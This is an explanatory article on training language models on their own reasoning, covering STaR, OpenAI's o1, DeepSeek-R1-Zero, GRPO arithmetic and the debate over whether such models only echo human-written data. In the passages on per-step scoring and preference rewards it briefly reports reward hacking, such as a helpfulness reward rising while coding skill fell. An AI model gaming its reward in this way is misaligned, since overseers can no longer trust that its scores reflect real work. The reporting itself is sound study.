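# Training on self-generated reasoning, and how it changes the link between a model's data and its knowledge

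## How a model is trained on its own reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The usual explanation of its abilities is that a company gathers a huge amount of text, most of it written by people, and adjusts the program until it predicts that text well. Many people conclude that a language model can only reflect what humans have already written.

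In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that had gone through a further kind of training. In the published versions of this training, a model writes out its own attempts at a problem, a program grades the answers, and the model is adjusted to make the successful attempts more likely. The model therefore learns partly from text that no person wrote. Researchers disagree about whether this loosens the link between a model's data and its knowledge, and much of the disagreement is about what exactly happens during training.

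### Pretraining, the base model and the chain of thought

In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The result of pretraining is called the base model. It continues text plausibly, and it can often answer questions because its training text contained many questions followed by answers.

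A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In OpenAI's forum talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI researcher Giambattista Parascandolo described an early example from 2021. He asked GPT-3 for the total weight of potatoes sold by a shop that sells 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilograms a bag. GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When he asked it to think about the problem first, it calculated 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and gave the correct total of 322. The model's parameters were the same both times. Each token a model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so it can use intermediate results that it has written down.

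The chains produced by this kind of prompting were short and unreliable. Parascandolo's explanation was that pretraining text contains few good examples of them, because "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere". A textbook, for example, prints the finished solution and leaves out the false starts. So his team let the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked.

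### The loop

The basic procedure has five steps.

1. Take a problem whose answer is on file.
2. Have the model write several attempts at it, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. The model picks its tokens partly at random, according to their probabilities, so the attempts differ.
3. Compare each final answer with the one on file.
4. Change the weights so that the correct attempts become more likely and, in most current versions, the wrong ones less likely.
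5. Move on to new problems, with the changed model now writing the attempts.

The automatic check in the third step is called the verifier. It may be an answer key, a set of unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and inspect the result) or a proof checker. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate text from outside sources, whereas in RLVR it generates the text itself, and the problem and the score come from outside.

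### STaR

The idea is older than o1. In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) worked with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, which is very small by present standards. They had thousands of questions with answers but no worked solutions, and they wanted the solutions without paying people to write them. They put a handful of worked examples in front of each question (ten, for the commonsense questions), had GPT-J write its reasoning and an answer, and discarded every attempt that ended in a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned GPT-J (trained it further) on the remaining attempts. The improved model wrote the next round of attempts, and they repeated the process until the scores stopped rising. To avoid overfitting, they started each round of fine-tuning from the original GPT-J, using the newest set of attempts.

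On its own, this loop stalls because problems the model never solves add nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this with a method they called rationalization. For each failed problem, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

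On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt to 72.5% after STaR. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3, thirty times larger, scored 73.0%. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the answers alone gave 60.0%, so including the self-written reasoning added 12.5 points. On grade-school mathematics, STaR raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for training on answers alone, but the model still failed most problems.

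The link to reinforcement learning is simple to write down. Let $x$ be a question, $y$ its correct answer, and $\hat r$ and $\hat y$ the reasoning and answer that the model samples. The quantity to maximise is the expected number of correct answers, and the direction in which to move the weights is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\right].$$

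The term with $\nabla \log p$ is the change in the weights that would make this attempt more likely. The factor in front of it is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so wrong attempts drop out of the sum, just as they do in the STaR filter. Zelikman and colleagues call their method an approximation to this formula because they sample cautiously and reuse each batch for several updates.

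The method also needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. It did not work with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on addition. Later work kept the core method and changed the details. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) groups STaR with follow-ups from 2023 and 2024 as ways of building a training set by sampling and verification.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, describes "a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively. Accuracy rose smoothly with the computing power used for this training, and also with the computing power used for each answer. OpenAI says the model learned to notice and correct mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and change approach when one is failing.

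The results that drew the most attention came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-problem test for strong high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, averaged 12%, while o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem. o1 reached 83% when the most common answer among 64 samples was taken as final, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples. Only the 12% and 74% figures are directly comparable, because the other two also depend on choosing among many attempts after training. The 12% is approximate, since an appendix to OpenAI's announcement lists GPT-4o at 9.3% with one sample and 13.4% by consensus of 64, but the gap is large either way. OpenAI has since added a notice to the announcement page listing o1 as deprecated.

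The announcement does not name the algorithm, describe the training problems or the reward, or give the amount of computing power used. It also does not confirm that the reward came from checking answers, though that is a reasonable guess. OpenAI chose to hide o1's raw chains of thought from users and show a summary written by the model instead. Its reasons were user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the chains. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the chains are not trained to follow company policy or user preferences, and it did not want to show users chains without that training. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, read "competitive advantage" as a wish to stop other developers training on the chains, and complained that users pay for reasoning tokens they cannot see.

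### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a recipe for training a model on its own reasoning and described two models. The purer experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. DeepSeek skipped them because human solutions often omit the reflection and checking that a learner needs, and imitating them might narrow what the model tries.

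A fixed template required the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and following the format. A rule compared final answers in mathematics with the reference, and a compiler ran programming answers against test cases. Each of the 10,400 training steps sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The run took roughly 101,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek-AI puts the cost at $202,000, excluding the pretraining of the base model.

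Over the run, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, lists a lower score of 71.0%. The reasoning chains grew longer throughout, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. Some of the improvement followed a change at step 8,200, when the engineers doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both length and accuracy jumped. Longer responses are not always better, and *OR Else* (2026) points to a known bias in this family of algorithms that can favour them.

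The same procedure did little for weaker starting models. DeepSeek first tried it on a 7-billion-weight model and a 16-billion-weight one. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their chains of reasoning became repetitive as they got longer. Size alone doesn't explain this, because DeepSeek also reports success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model.

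### One update with numbers

DeepSeek's algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Its central idea is to grade each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. If attempt $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward of all the attempts at that question and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, a measure of their spread. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO does without it and so saves a great deal of memory.

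Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question and two are correct. Leave the format reward aside and score 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Two attempts lie 0.75 above the mean and six lie 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance. The standard deviation is then 0.463 and the advantages +1.62 and −0.54.)

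The weights now change to increase the average, over the eight attempts, of each attempt's advantage multiplied by a ratio. This ratio is the attempt's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Making one correct attempt 10% more likely adds 0.1 × 1.73/8, or about 0.022, to the average, while making a wrong one 10% more likely subtracts about 0.007. Unlike STaR, this update also uses failed attempts, though each has a smaller effect here than a correct one because most attempts failed.

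How hard the update pushes depends on how many attempts succeeded:

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A single correct answer to a hard question is reinforced most strongly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the wider family of methods, describes this as a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In the top and bottom rows, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For a weak model, the top row is the usual case. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) found that early attempts by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with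 half a billion weights, often included no correct answer. That study concerned training without an answer key, but a key would not have helped with those questions.

Two mechanisms keep the update from going too far. The first, called clipping, is a limit on the ratio. With a limit of 0.2, a correct attempt earns no further credit once it has become 20% more likely. DeepSeek used a much looser limit of 10 in the first reinforcement stage of its second model, DeepSeek-R1, because a tight limit cut off learning for many tokens. The second mechanism is a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. For R1-Zero, the engineers replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift within each stretch of training but did not hold the finished model close to the base model.

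### Credit for the whole attempt

An attempt may run to thousands of tokens, and GRPO in this form gives every one of them the same advantage. In one attempt at the potato problem, the model adds 29 and 17 to get 45, then multiplies 45 by 7 to get 322. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel and the answer matches the key. If this is one of two successes in eight attempts, all its tokens get an advantage of +1.73, even those stating the wrong sum. In another of the eight, the model correctly finds 203 and 119 but adds them to get 312, so every token gets −0.58, even those in the correct steps.

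Over millions of attempts this should partly even out, since sound steps lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do. It evens out less when it is easier to be right by luck. A random guess on a five-option test is right one time in five, and Zelikman and colleagues found plenty of bad reasoning among GPT-J's correct answers. One common pattern was to assert that the answer must have a certain property, assert that one of the options has it, and stop there. When they made sampling more random to collect more correct attempts, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and models trained on these did worse. In the arithmetic tasks, the written steps eventually became meaningless.

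DeepSeek tried scoring each reasoning step separately but gave it up for three reasons. It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model as the judge can also lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problem. So DeepSeek based R1-Zero's reward only on the final answer and the format.

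### Three kinds of training that resemble it

In distillation, one model trains on text written by another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 samples and fine-tuned several smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. Despite its name, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a Qwen model that learned to imitate R1's text, with no reinforcement learning afterward. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore treats R1-Zero, R1 and the distilled students as separate cases. If a distilled student solves a problem it couldn't solve before, the obvious source of that ability is the teacher, so the student's gains are weak evidence of what a model can learn from itself.

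Distillation also tends to work better than reinforcement learning for small models. DeepSeek-AI ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B and got 47.0% on AIME 2024, while distilling R1 into the same base model gave 72.6%. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports averages across DeepSeek's benchmarks of 71.55 for distillation and 58.45 for reinforcement learning alone. It also cites a comparison by Mistral in which the gap was much narrower, 60.71 to 58.91. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, later runs using only reinforcement learning on the same Qwen base model reached 60.4% on AIME 2024, well above DeepSeek's 47.0%.

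Distillation is hard to distinguish from self-training when the teacher and student share a base model. To build R1, DeepSeek sampled solutions from a partly trained version of the model, kept the correct and readable ones, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on them. This could be called distillation from an earlier version of the model or one very large round of STaR.

Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses selected text, often rich in worked reasoning. As in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of text it did not write. If other models wrote that text, the model can start reinforcement learning with reasoning habits it picked up from them, and an observer who sees only the final stage may think it discovered those habits there. This can happen without anyone planning it. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic text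 in V3-Base's pretraining data, but it found that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. The Qwen2-Math-7B experiment was partly a check on this, since that model was released in August 2024, before o1 came out and o1-style reasoning could spread across the web.

Training on human preferences uses the same kind of algorithm with a different reward. People, or a model in their place, choose which of two answers they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and its prediction becomes the reward. This suits tasks such as writing, where no answer key exists. DeepSeek added preference rewards to R1's rule-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final stage. It used its own model, DeepSeek-V3, to make the pairwise judgements for helpfulness. The final stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how much a judge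 likes the answers, from 62.1 to 87.6, while AIME 2024 rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. DeepSeek kept the preference phase short because a learned reward is easy to exploit. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that such rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the reasoning solid.

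### What people still supply

Even R1-Zero, which saw no human-written solutions during its reinforcement learning, depended on people at nearly every other point.

| Input | STaR | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | GPT-J's text collection | 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books | The same |
| Problems | 9,741 commonsense questions, 7,473 school mathematics problems, generated sums | Mathematics, coding and logic questions | About 26,000 mathematics, 17,000 coding, 22,000 science and 15,000 logic questions, plus general requests |
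| Answer keys | Answers supplied with the datasets | Reference answers and test cases | The same |
| Verifier | Match with the key | Answer matching, code execution, format check | The same, plus learned reward models |
| Starter examples | About ten worked solutions in the prompt | None | Thousands of chains of thought |

Some of R1's training data came from software rather than people. A program generated some of the logic puzzles. Programming-contest sites do not publish their test cases, so for 7,655 contest problems DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate tests, then kept the tests that accepted correct submissions and caught faulty ones. The mathematics questions came from exams and from competitions held before 2023. DeepSeek left out problems that ask for a proof because it had no dependable way to mark them, so the model could practise only the parts of mathematics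 where its answers could be checked.

R1 and R1-Zero differ most in that only R1 was given starter examples. To make them, annotators rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then produced more examples in the same style, and people checked them. DeepSeek-AI says it did this mainly to make the product more pleasant to use, since R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. R1-Zero had only the template, an instruction to reason before answering with no example of how to do it.

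## The view that these models still reflect human-written data

One view is that a model trained on its own reasoning still only reflects human-written data, because people supply so much of what goes into the training. This view combines three claims. The first, about origin, is that everything the model knows comes from text that people wrote. The second, about imitation, is that the model writes what a person would have written in the same place. The third, about a ceiling, is that the model cannot do better than its data.

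A model can learn everything it knows from human-written data and still differ from that data in how it reasons and which answers it gets right. Similarly, suppose a student learns arithmetic entirely from one textbook, which has misprints in its answers. She may set out her sums in a shorthand that the book never uses, and she may correctly solve a sum whose answer is misprinted.

Training on self-generated reasoning weakens the claim about origin the least, because the base model, the problems and the answer keys all trace back to people. The verifier's verdict is an exception, to a degree that depends on the subject. In mathematics with an answer key, the verifier compares the model's answer with one already on file. In programming, the verdict depends on what the code does when it runs, and nobody needs to have written that result down beforehand.

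The imitation claim is harder to defend, because the reward in RLVR does not depend on whether the reasoning resembles human writing. R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Few people write mathematics that way, but the mixing did not lower the model's reward as long as its answers were right.

Whether human-written data sets a ceiling on these models depends on what counts as doing better than the data. After training, R1-Zero did far better on AIME than its base model typically did. It did not surpass the best human solutions, since strong students also solve AIME problems. Its gains also do not show whether the base model would have found the same solutions given enough attempts.

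### Where the claim comes from

The best-known statement of this view predates reasoning models. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, based on the probabilities of how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that language pairs forms with meanings, but training text contains only the forms. In their account, readers find the output coherent because they treat any fluent text as an attempt to communicate.

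"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) discusses BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had not gone through anything like RLVR. Bender, Gebru and colleagues did expect high test scores, because they thought a large model might handle linguistic form well enough to "cheat its way through tests" of understanding. They cited work in which researchers removed superficial cues from the test questions and so exposed the models' reliance on them. A good result on AIME would therefore not have refuted their argument. The verifier is a bigger difficulty for it, at least in programming, because a unit test connects a piece of text with something that happens outside the text. But a unit test does not supply a listener or an intention to communicate, and much of the argument rests on those. The paper also discusses models that train on other models' output. It treats this as a hazard, because a later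 model can take in an earlier one's biased text and spread it further, and it does not consider a loop that checks the text first.

Bender later summarized the imitation claim in slides for a medical audience, writing that language models "are trained to mimic human language use". This accurately describes pretraining but omits a stage of training in which the reward does not depend on whether the text looks human.

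The other famous image is the writer Ted Chiang's 2023 comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG software shrinks a photograph by discarding detail, and the software that displays the file fills the gaps with plausible pixels. Willison (2023) summarised the analogy as lossy compression of a vast amount of information, with grammatically correct interpolation filling in the missing parts. Taken literally, the image supports both the origin claim and the ceiling claim, since a compressed copy holds no detail that the original lacked. It fits RLVR less well, because RLVR grades the model's guesses and then changes the model that made them, while displaying a JPEG involves no such feedback.

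*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest academic statement of this view. It groups language models with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use information that others have gathered. A market price compresses what thousands of buyers and producers know into one number, and a language model similarly compresses a collection of text. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

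Their version of the origin claim includes not only text but also the workers who rate model outputs, the programmers, and the users whose prompts draw the information out, so it easily covers answer keys and annotated starter examples. They place the ceiling higher than the JPEG comparison suggests. They expect models to be least accurate where the training data is thin or the situation is new, but they think models could reveal patterns in human culture that are "invisible to any particular human".

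The article appeared in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek published its training method, and has one sentence about reasoning models. Farrell and colleagues write that even the newest chain-of-thought models "regularly begin from dialogue with their human users". This is true of how people use the models, but it does not describe how developers train them.

Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, was blunter in a blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). He describes a language model as a probability model fitted to reproduce the distribution of its training text. The fitting also smooths, or treats similar contexts alike, so the model can respond sensibly to a prompt that appears nowhere in that text. He concludes that such models "aren't reasoning systems". In a footnote, however, he allows that developers can deliberately aim for a different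 distribution, that training on human feedback already does so to some extent, and that the possibilities for "tilting" a model this way are huge. RLVR is a clear case of tilting, so this exception considerably weakens the imitation claim.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, keep to the earlier position. They call language models "no more than coarse-grainings" of their training text, and also no less. A coarse-graining is a simplified summary that keeps the main features. Developers then post-process the summary so that it converses more naturally and carries out harder tasks. Self-training would presumably count as post-processing, a term that makes it sound like a minor final step. Farrell and Shalizi also point out that someone with access to a model and its text collection can trace an output back to particular source texts and their authors. For a model trained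 on its own reasoning, part of that trail would lead to the model's own attempts, which no person wrote, and would reach human authors only through the base model.

People can accept that these models derive from human-written data without having a low opinion of them. Underwood's *A more interesting upside of AI* treats both the dismissive "parrot" and the friendlier "cultural technology" as responses to the fact that models advanced by learning to imitate large collections of text and images. Underwood adds that writing began as a passive echo of speech and later made possible the novel, the index and the scientific paper.

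### The case that training only selects

None of these texts examines RLVR in detail, but a good argument can be made for their position. During training, the model generates attempts, and a verifier, such as an answer key, marks some of them as right. The verifier contributes no reasoning, so training reinforces only chains of thought that the model has already written. At the start of the run, the base model writes the attempts, drawing on its pretraining. Later attempts come from a model that differs from the base model only because of earlier selections, so no new ideas are added from outside, however long the run lasts.

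Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, based on evidence from open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion weights. The base versions of these models solved at least as many problems as the trained versions when both had enough attempts.

A piece of mathematics makes the argument exact. Write $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the base model gives to attempt $y$ at question $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the trained model's probability. Let $r$ be the reward, 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model:

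$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The distribution that maximises $J$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

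To see why, let $Z$ be the sum of the right-hand side over all attempts, so that dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $\pi^*$ into $J$ and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second term is the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. This divergence is never negative, so $J$ is largest when it is zero, which happens when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

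The ideal trained model is therefore the base model with its probabilities reweighted. The formula multiplies the weight of every correct attempt by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and leaves the weight of every wrong attempt unchanged. If the base model writes a correct algebraic solution four times as often as a correct geometric one, so does the ideal trained model. Sampling from the base model until an attempt matches the answer key would give the same mix of correct solutions, though this could take many attempts.

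With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148.4. It multiplies the odds of success, which are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. A success rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101. Multiplying by 148.4 gives odds of 1.50, which is a success rate of 1.50/2.50, or 60%. The table also shows what happens when the finished model becomes the new starting point and the procedure runs again.

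| Base model's success rate | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% | 99.997% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 95.7% | 99.97% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 77% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of results looks much like sharpening, which makes answers more likely that a model could already produce. The trained model usually solves problems that the base model solves once in a hundred attempts, but problems that the base model solves once in a million attempts remain practically out of reach, and those it never solves remain unsolved. On this reading, the base model limits what the trained model can solve, and RLVR brings the model's ordinary performance closer to that limit.

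### Absent, or only rare

The argument rests mainly on the bottom row of the table, but strictly speaking no language model is ever in that row. The last step of the calculation turns each token's score into a probability with an exponential function, which never reaches zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of these token probabilities, so it is never zero either. Zeros come only from rounding or from sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues, for instance, sampled at each step from only the most likely tokens, keeping enough to cover 95% of the probability.

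The base model could already have written any given solution, but the same is true of any text. Even a program that picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 will produce a particular 100-token proof about once in 10<sup>500</sup> attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that base models find correct solutions within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is feasible. Qu (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Primitives and Paths*. No finite number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one, so Qu asks whether a model has "effective" support for a solution, meaning that complete solutions turn up often enough to find within a feasible number of attempts.

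This makes the ceiling a matter of degree, which depends on the training budget and the number of rounds. Three rounds with $\beta = 0.2$ multiply the odds by about 3.3 million, exactly as a single round with a third of that penalty would, and they turn one success in a million into 77%. Dog breeders also only select, and repeated selection turned wolves into dachshunds. DeepSeek did something similar when it kept renewing R1-Zero's reference copy, which split the run into 26 stretches. But nothing guarantees that any one stretch reached its optimum, so the table doesn't predict R1-Zero's scores.

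The formula assumes that training takes account of every possible attempt, including those that nobody samples. In practice, the verifier can reward a rare success only if it is sampled, which favours the sceptics' view. With 16 attempts at a question, as in R1-Zero's training, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success. If it succeeds one time in a million, the chance is about 0.0016%, and without a success the model learns nothing from the question. Qu observed this in made-up composition tasks with three small language models. Some of the models could reliably carry out every component of a task but still failed to improve, because no complete solution came up during training. For such a problem considered alone, the 77% in the table is unattainable, and the practical ceiling is lower than the formula suggests.

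The penalty is also optional, as Yue and colleagues note in describing the standard algorithms. Lowering $\beta$ towards zero makes the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ grow without limit, so the ideal model's success rate approaches 100% from any starting rate above zero. With no penalty, any mix of correct solutions is optimal. A model that always wrote the geometric solution would score as well as one that kept the base model's four-to-one preference for algebra. Training still starts from the base model, which produces the first attempts. But the goal of training no longer includes staying close to the base model, so the mathematics no longer supports describing the trained model as a reweighted version of it.

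Another weakness is that a patient person with an answer key can sample from the base model until an attempt is correct, but only for questions whose answers are already known. R1-Zero was tested on the AIME without an answer key. Training with the verifier had changed its weights so that it more often wrote correct solutions to questions it had not practised on, which a filter on a fixed list of problems cannot do.

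This happens because all of a language model's probabilities come from the same weights, so an update that makes one attempt more likely also changes the probabilities of many texts the model never sampled. The reweighting formula treats each question separately, so it leaves out this effect, which can be very large. Suppose a problem needs ten steps, and the base model gets each step right a quarter of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.25<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a million. It then trains on one-step and two-step problems, where it succeeds often enough to learn, until it gets each step right 90% of the time. Its chance of solving the ten-step problem is now 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, even though it never solved a ten-step problem during training.

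Real reasoning steps are not independent, and skill at short problems does not always carry over to long ones, but the example shows how a model could learn to succeed in the table's one-in-a-million case without the lucky sample. A defender of the ceiling claim can reply that the model could already do each step a quarter of the time, and that it learned to do so from human text. That is a fair reply, but it supports only the weaker claim that the base model must already have the parts of the solution. The claim in the table is that the base model must already be able to produce the whole solution at a useful rate.

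## The view that they learn things no human wrote

The opposing view is that a program can learn from the results of its own attempts, and that what it learns may appear nowhere in human writing. Its supporters usually begin with board games, where programs have become stronger than any human player without studying human games.

### Go and chess without human games

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves in a large collection of human games, then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind left out the human games when it trained AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which is described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017). AlphaGo Zero had only the rules and began by playing at random.

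AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore about 1,600 continuations. Because the search looks ahead, it usually picks better moves than the network would alone. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce

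$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a .$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and $v$ is the network's estimate of it. The network gave move $a$ the probability $p_a$, and the search gave it $\pi_a$. The first part is smallest when the network predicts the result correctly, and the second is smallest when its move probabilities match those of the search. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.) If the network gives a move 10% and the search gives it 60%, training pushes the 10% up towards 60%. The network therefore learns to immediately pick moves that used to require a search, which makes the next search stronger.

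After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and came to favor some variations that people had not played. It was slow to learn ladders, a capturing sequence that human beginners learn early.

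AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In chess it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. It later played Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games and losing 6.

For these programs, the claims about origin, imitation and a ceiling are all false, at least if "data" means records of human play. People still supplied the rules, the search procedure and the network design.

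### From imitation to experience

In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton extend the argument beyond games. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They accept that imitating people can make a system competent at many things, but they don't think it can take the system past human knowledge. In mathematics, programming and science, they argue, developers have used up most of the good human data or soon will. They say further progress needs data that improves as the learner does, which the learner can get by interacting with its environment. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, which started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated some 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

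Silver and Sutton also worry that systems will inherit human mistakes. A system trained to reproduce the thinking of people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the physics of 300 years ago would have gone no further than Newtonian mechanics. They argue that a system has to make predictions, act, and observe what happens to do better, so its reward should depend on the consequences of its actions. For example, a system can't learn that a cake recipe is better than an expert thinks if the expert scores the recipe without baking it, but it can if someone eats the cake and reports how it tastes.

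RLVR only partly fits this description, because a unit test measures a consequence of the model's output, while an answer key only checks whether the output matches a known answer. Much of the essay concerns systems that act in the world over months or years, so it is more a forecast than an account of how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero.

In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the researchers behind o1 described the shift from imitating text to solving problems. Lightman had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to improve language models at mathematics, partly with systems built for that purpose. A model trained by reinforcement learning then outscored all of those systems. When he read its chains of thought, he saw it identify a failing approach and go back to try another. He had doubted that a program that predicts one token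 after another would ever do this.

Lightman also recalled a programming problem that o1 kept trying to solve by a strange method. His colleagues with competition experience couldn't explain the method, but it worked. He thought the model hadn't learned the usual solution and had kept trying until it found another, which he did not consider a stroke of genius. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, the model got half credit on a problem that most people did badly on, and barely started one that most people did well on. These anecdotes suggest that o1 was not copying human solutions, but not that its solutions were better.

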